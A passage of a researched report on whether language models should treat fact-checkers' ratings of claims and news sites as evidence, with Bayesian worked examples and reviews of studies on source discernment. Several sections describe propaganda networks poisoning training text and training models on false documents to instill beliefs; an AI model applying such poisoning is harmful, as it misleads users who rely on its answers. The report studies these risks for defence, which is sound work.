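Without an outside rater, the developer also controls the answer key, and it has its own interests. The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* included protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its aims. A company with that aim might prefer answers that avoid trouble to answers that express accurate confidence, and outsiders would have no rater's list to inspect.

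### Where the beliefs come from

A model's estimates come from its training text, including whatever state media and the Pravda network have put there. Kalai and colleagues prove their bounds for error-free training text. They expect higher error rates with real text because models can reproduce falsehoods in it.

The theory they built on is even less tied to truth. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the earlier Kalai–Vempala framework defines a fact as any statement that the source of the documents can produce. By that definition, a model trained on Pravda articles would not be hallucinating if it repeated the Merz story, but would be if it gave a correct account that appeared in none of them.

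Good average calibration is no protection, because a propagandist needs to change only a few beliefs. In this invented example, a model gives 1,000 claims a 90% chance of being true:

| Claims held at 90% | Number | Actually true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims | 950 | 893 | 94% |
| Claims that a propaganda network has planted | 50 | 7 | 14% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The model is perfectly calibrated at this level and honest about every claim. But it is badly wrong about the 50 planted ones, and a standard calibration test would not reveal this. A false-claim list targets those claims. Where the rater has investigated them, the list will nearly always be more accurate than the model's own opinion.

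Honesty doesn't stop the developer from instilling false beliefs either. A model trained on false documents, as in Slocum et al., would sincerely report the false beliefs it had learned, so it would pass a test like MASK while misleading users who asked about them.

### Are models' judgments of news sites independent?

If models could judge sources well on their own, a developer would have less reason to buy ratings. Loru and colleagues compared three models' judgments with NewsGuard's. The models usually agreed with NewsGuard about unreliable sites but agreed less often about reliable ones. GPT-4o mini called a third of the reliable sites unreliable.

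Another comparison covered 977 sites rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. The models matched its verdict on more than 90% of the sites with high or low credibility. They disagreed with each other about sites with medium credibility, as fact-checkers do about half-true claims. GPT-4o mini rated 75% of these sites unreliable and Llama 66%, while Gemini split them almost evenly between reliable and unreliable.

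High agreement may not independently confirm the raters' verdicts, because the models had probably read about many of these sites. Media Bias/Fact Check and Wikipedia's editors publish their verdicts on the open web, and news articles often describe particular sites as unreliable. A model that has learned those opinions will agree with the raters without evaluating the sites itself, and it will repeat their mistakes.

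The models' explanations suggest that they also relied on surface cues. Loru and colleagues asked them for keywords behind each verdict. For unreliable sites, the models often gave "sensationalism" and "conspiracy theories", and they picked out words such as "deep state" and "natural cures" from the homepages. For reliable sites, they often cited neutral language and local news. These cues are reasonable but easy to fake. A partisan site made to look like a small-town newspaper has the cues of a reliable site, and chatbots cited many such sites in NewsGuard's September 2026 audit.

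The models also seem to have used politics as a cue. Right-leaning words appeared more often in their descriptions of unreliable sites, which may help explain why they rated right-leaning outlets more harshly than NewsGuard did.

Researchers could measure how independent a model's ratings are by hiding each outlet's name, or by using sites that opened after the model's training data ends. If agreement with raters stayed high, the model's ratings would be based on the content, whereas a sharp drop would mean they had been based mostly on information about the outlets memorized in training.

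### Who would judge truthfulness

*Truthful AI* (2021), by Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, proposed holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness, with outside institutions that would test systems before release and rule on complaints afterward. The standard would require systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. It would not require them to be right every time.

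They prefer truthfulness for practical reasons. A judge can check a statement against the evidence without knowing what the system believes, but judging honesty requires trusting one of the four imperfect measures of belief. Unlike a list that marks every entry "false", the negligence test also makes an exception for a system that gave the best answer available at the time.

Evans and colleagues worried most that political interests could capture the institutions that decide what counts as true, and that a standard meant to prevent falsehoods would then serve censorship and propaganda. Both sides of the American dispute over NewsGuard raise this fear, since conservatives believe that NewsGuard is captured and NewsGuard believes that the FTC is.

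Capture would probably do less damage to a calibrated model than to one that follows a list of false claims. If someone corrupted 50 entries in the list, the model following it would be wrong about those 50 claims. Corrupting 50 of the 20,000 answers in a calibration set like Damani and colleagues' would change 0.25% of the answer key and probably have little effect on any particular claim. Manipulating the text a calibrated model learns from would be a more effective way to change its beliefs, and the Pravda network already seems to be doing this.

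## Can a model treat outside ratings as evidence rather than as the definition of truth?

A model could weigh a rater's verdict along with other evidence, as a jury weighs a witness's statement, so a developer doesn't have to choose between the rater's verdicts and the model's own estimates. If the rater lists a claim as false, how far that should move the model's estimate depends on how often the rater lists false claims and how often it lists true ones by mistake.

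### Updating on a listing

Suppose a model gives a claim a 40% chance of being false, and the rater lists 90% of false claims of this kind and 10% of true ones. Out of 1,000 such claims, the rater would list 360 of the 400 false ones and 60 of the 600 true ones. So 360 of the 420 listed claims are false, and the listing should raise the model's estimate to about 86%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

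odds after the listing = odds before × (share of false claims listed / share of true claims listed).

The model starts with odds of 2 to 3 that the claim is false. The listing multiplies them by 9, which gives 6 to 1, or about 86%. Training on the label "false" would push the estimate toward 100%, although one in seven listed claims like this one is true.

| Evidence | Odds that the claim is false | Chance that it is false |
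|---|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| One listing | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| A second listing from an independent rater | 54 to 1 | 98% |
| A second listing from a rater that copied the first | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| One listing, on a topic where the rater lists 30% of true claims | 2 to 1 | 67% |

Two raters are independent if their mistakes are unrelated. A rater that copies all of another's listings would repeat a claim whether it was true or false, so its agreement adds no evidence. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosophical paper on how non-experts can choose between experts, proves this for a guru with blind followers. A follower's agreement also adds no evidence if it copies only 80% of the guru's opinions, regardless of whether they are true.

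Coady replied in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general and that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle may fail, for example, when a rater chooses carefully whom to copy, because that choice is some evidence that the first rater is good. But a developer that already knows the first rater's error rates learns nothing more from the copy.

Real raters are usually only partly independent of each other. If the second rater copied half of the first one's listings and judged the rest independently, its listing would raise the estimate from 86% to only 91%. PolitiFact and NewsGuard relied on the same scientific article about the origin of COVID-19, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations.

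The table's last row shows why a developer needs error rates for each topic. Using the rater's overall rate would give 86%, when the correct figure is 67%. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes the same problem as a core limitation of giving each source one global rating, because a source can be credible about some kinds of claims and not others.

This method also limits the effect of a mistaken listing when the model already has strong evidence for a claim. If the model had given the claim a 1% chance of being false, the listing would raise that to only about 8%. But the model's estimate may already reflect the rater's opinion, because the debunk may have been in its pretraining data. Multiplying the odds by 9 would then count the same evidence twice. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that models which process both images and text already carry judgments about the credibility of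 news brands.

A developer could build this by having software calculate the estimate when a question matches a listing, or by fine-tuning the model toward an estimate of 86% instead of 100%. Both methods require knowing the rater's error rates.

### Estimating a rater's error rates

One way to estimate them is to check old verdicts against later evidence. Goldman gives the example of an eclipse predicted for Santa Fe in 2130. Only an astronomer can judge the prediction today, but anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it on the day. Some disputed news stories also become easy to check when a court releases records or a government publishes data.

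The developer would need claims that the rater examined while their truth was still uncertain, including claims the rater decided not to list. To estimate a wrongful listing rate of about 10% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 138 true claims on each topic. The results could also overstate the rater's accuracy, because claims that later evidence settles may have been easier to judge than those that stay in dispute.

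With several raters, a developer can estimate error rates without knowing which claims are true. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, devised the method for errors in patient records. Applied to raters of claims, it works like this:

1. Start with a rough guess about each claim, such as the majority verdict.
2. Use these guesses to estimate how often each rater lists false claims and true ones.
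3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each claim is false, which gives more weight to the better raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

A developer can sometimes work out how accurate raters are from how often they agree. Suppose raters A, B and C are right 95%, 90% and 80% of the time, are equally accurate on true and false claims, and make their mistakes independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so A and B agree on 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of claims. A and C agree on 77%, and B and C on 74%. If all three do better than chance, only accuracies of 95%, 90% and 80% produce those agreement rates.

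Estimating raters' accuracy from how often they agree fails badly if the raters aren't independent. Suppose A is right 95% of the time, B is right 80% of the time, and C copies B. A agrees with each of the others on 77% of claims, while B and C always agree. The estimated accuracy would be 100% for B and C but only 77% for A, the best of the three. Raters with the same political bias could cause a milder version of this error. The method also needs claims that several raters have checked, and fact-checkers rarely check the same claims.

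### Choosing between raters

A developer without good error rates is in much the same position as a novice facing two experts who disagree. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that the novice can use, and each has a counterpart for raters:

- **Arguments.** A model can check a debunk's cited documents. Even where it can't, it may notice that one rater answers every objection and the other answers none.
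- **Agreement from other experts.** This counts only as far as the experts are independent.
- **Assessments by other experts.** Membership of the International Fact-Checking Network is one example, though it certifies a rater's methods more than its verdicts.
- **Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a comparison of studies of cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. By the same reasoning, a model should discount NewsGuard's audits of its competitors more than its verdict on Friedrich Merz and the drones.
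- **Track records.** Goldman thinks these may be the best evidence available to a novice.

A model is better placed to judge outside raters than Goldman's novice, who has no usable opinions about the subject. The model has its own estimate of whether a claim is true, and it can often check a rater's verdicts against other information it has.

### Do current models weigh sources sensibly?

The available tests suggest that models are poor at treating outside ratings as evidence. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave three small models four-choice questions with a hint from a professor, a friend or the user's dog. All three models moved toward the suggested answer, even when the hint came from the dog.

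The researchers then told two of the models how accurate the source was and compared their responses with Bayes' rule. If the source is right with probability r, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random, its hint should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by 3r/(1 − r). At 25% accuracy this is 1, so the hint should have no effect. Both models moved toward the suggested answer even when the stated accuracy was 25% or zero. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have multiplied the odds by about 360. On average it multiplied them by about 4 for the Qwen model and 1.5 for the Gemma model. These models have only 2 to 4 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

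Models also differ greatly in how they respond to a source's stated accuracy. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a Gemma model adopted a source's wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the source was described as 20% reliable, and 58.6% of the time when it was described as 90% reliable. Claude's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%, while the rates for GPT and Qwen models hardly changed. A large increase is not necessarily a fault, since following a source described as 90% reliable can be reasonable, but a model that ignores stated reliability can't use a rater's error rates.

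In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) used 132 real news sites, with reliability scores combined from existing ratings. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that one of the sites had given a particular figure, and asked again. The models were barely more likely to revise their answers for a reliable site than for an unreliable one. A site's popularity had about twice as much effect as its reliability, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better at recognizing figures that would bring them closer to the truth, but no better at distinguishing between sources.

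Many of the questions concerned old surveys and development statistics, for which a news site's rating may be a weak guide. But simple instructions helped, such as telling the model to rate the source's reliability before revising its answer. So part of the problem seems to be that models don't use the information they have about sources unless prompted to.

### Teaching a model which sources to trust

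A developer could try to teach this during training. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn to absorb more from a source that has proved reliable. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages.

In stage one, the training data used meaningless aliases for famous people, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. It included statements about who each alias was, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two random strings, which marked its source. Statements with the reliable tag matched the answers. For example, a statement identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, and the answers about "xyz" described a queen. Statements with the unreliable tag did not match the answers.

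Stage two trained the model only on statements about new aliases, with the same tags but no questions. When the researchers asked about these aliases, the model answered better if the statement had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in stage two rewarded it for treating the tags differently, so it must have learned to do so in stage one.

The effect was small but statistically significant, and it was stronger in larger models. The researchers used artificial data and could not fully explain the result. When asked directly who an alias referred to, the model did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it had learned to trust the reliable source.

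A model also learns a trusted source's mistakes more readily. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model learned false statements with the reliable tag better than true statements with the unreliable one. If NewsGuard's debunks carried a trusted tag, a model might learn NewsGuard's few wrong verdicts especially well.

This doesn't contradict Slocum and colleagues, who found that famous names in false documents made no difference, because their documents never disagreed.

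Real training text already has a kind of tag, its web address, but developers usually leave it out. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a study of models' media literacy, argues that models therefore have to tell sources apart mainly by style. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put each document's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10% so that the model could also work without it. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model matched the average test scores of one trained normally on 50% more text.

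Replacing each domain name with a random string worked equally well, so the model didn't need to know a site's name or reputation. The researchers think the addresses helped by grouping documents from the same source. The model may have learned which groups were useful, or it may just have organized the text better, so the result doesn't show that it learned which sites to trust.

The addresses gave the researchers some control over the finished model. It scored 60.9% on a test of common sense when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. A developer could put a reliability score in the same place and keep low-rated text in the training data instead of removing it. However, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in artificial data that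 such labels can make a model worse at interpreting short prompts that lack them.

### Showing the model a rating with each document

A chatbot that searches the web can receive a credibility label with each page. Pan, Cao and colleagues (*Not All Contexts Are Equal*, 2024) found that existing models made little use of such labels, so they fine-tuned models on about 15,000 examples with documents labeled high, medium or low. They then asked the models 480 questions about recent news, supplying three fake articles for every real one. Llama 2 7B answered 21.3% correctly with the labels but no extra training, and 44.2% after the training.

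Most of that gain probably came from ordinary fine-tuning, because a version trained on similar data without labels got 38.3%. The labels helped more on questions where some documents were out of date. Keeping low-credibility documents and labeling them also worked better than discarding them, since some contained useful information. But the researchers knew which articles were fake when they assigned the labels, whereas a real rater would sometimes be wrong.

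Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, used real ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. They collected 611 claims for which Google returned both supporting and opposing pages, and tried the ratings at different stages:

| How the ratings were used | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 71.4% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| To remove pages from low-rated sources | 71.5% | 78.4% | 77.7% |
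| To rank passages by credibility as well as relevance | 67.8% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| As a description of the source beside each passage | 73.2% | 79.2% | 79.9% |

Ranking by credibility made the answers worse, perhaps because the most reputable page is often not the one that addresses the claim. Descriptions beside the passages helped all three models slightly. About 80% of the claims were false, so a program that always answered "no" would have done about as well as the best model. The descriptions still improved Llama's and Mistral's scores by about two points on a measure that gives true and false claims equal weight.

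Software can also estimate credibility without a rater, as *CrEst* (2025) does by measuring how closely the retrieved documents agree. This could be risky for news, because thousands of copied Pravda articles agree with one another.

### Naming the rater and requiring agreement

The simplest way to treat an outside rating as evidence is to attribute it. A chatbot could write, "NewsGuard rates this false because nobody staged the drone incidents", link to the debunk, and give its own estimate of whether the claim is true. The user could check the reason, and the model wouldn't have to present the rater's opinion as its own. Bing Chat did something similar in 2023 when it cited NewsGuard's rating of the BBC.

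A developer could also require agreement between people who usually disagree, as X does with Community Notes. X's scoring formula predicts how helpful a user will find a note as

μ + i_user + i_note + f_user × f_note,

where μ is the average, i_user measures how generous the user is, and the two f terms measure how well the user's viewpoint matches the note's. If only one side likes a note, the f terms explain its votes, and i_note stays low. X publishes a note when i_note is high enough.

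The equivalent for raters would be to give a listing more weight if organizations with different politics had confirmed it. Such organizations are less likely to make the same mistakes, so the second verdict counts for closer to the full factor of 9. This approach covers fewer claims, since about nine in ten of the proposed notes that Renault and colleagues studied did not pass. A claim can also fail because one side rejects a well-established fact.

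Only some of these methods have had a test with real ratings:

| Method | Judgments used in the test | From real raters? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability tags in fine-tuning (Krasheninnikov and colleagues) | Random tags that the researchers made reliable or unreliable | No |
| Addresses in pretraining (Gao and colleagues) | Real web addresses without ratings | No |
| Training on credibility labels (Pan and colleagues) | The researchers' own labels | No |
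| Source descriptions beside passages (Ge and colleagues) | Media Bias/Fact Check | Yes |
| Prompts to consider reliability (Ashkinaze and colleagues) | A composite of existing ratings | Yes |
| Agreement across political camps (Renault and colleagues) | X users' votes | Yes, but on social media posts, not models' answers |

Microsoft used attribution with NewsGuard's ratings in a product, but that was not a controlled test of whether it made answers more accurate.

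### What it costs

Attributed answers are longer, and a user who asks a simple question may not want a rater's reasoning and a probability. The extra text can also be hard for a model to process. Ge and colleagues suspect that Qwen 2 gained least from the source descriptions because it handled long inputs poorly.

Attribution can also create false balance. If a chatbot wrote that NewsGuard rates the claim that vaccines cause autism as false but other sources disagree, a user might think scientists are evenly divided. The model can avoid this by stating its own conclusion plainly when the evidence is overwhelming, and describing disagreements between sources only when the claim is uncertain.

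Finally, users may ignore the ratings. Someone who distrusts NewsGuard might reject a correct debunking because it cites NewsGuard. Even people without that distrust may benefit little. Ge and colleagues asked four language researchers to judge claims with conflicting evidence, and adding Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings raised their accuracy only from 49.5% to 50.3%. The test used 20 claims, so it can't rule out a larger benefit, but it gives developers little reason to assume that users will make good use of ratings.
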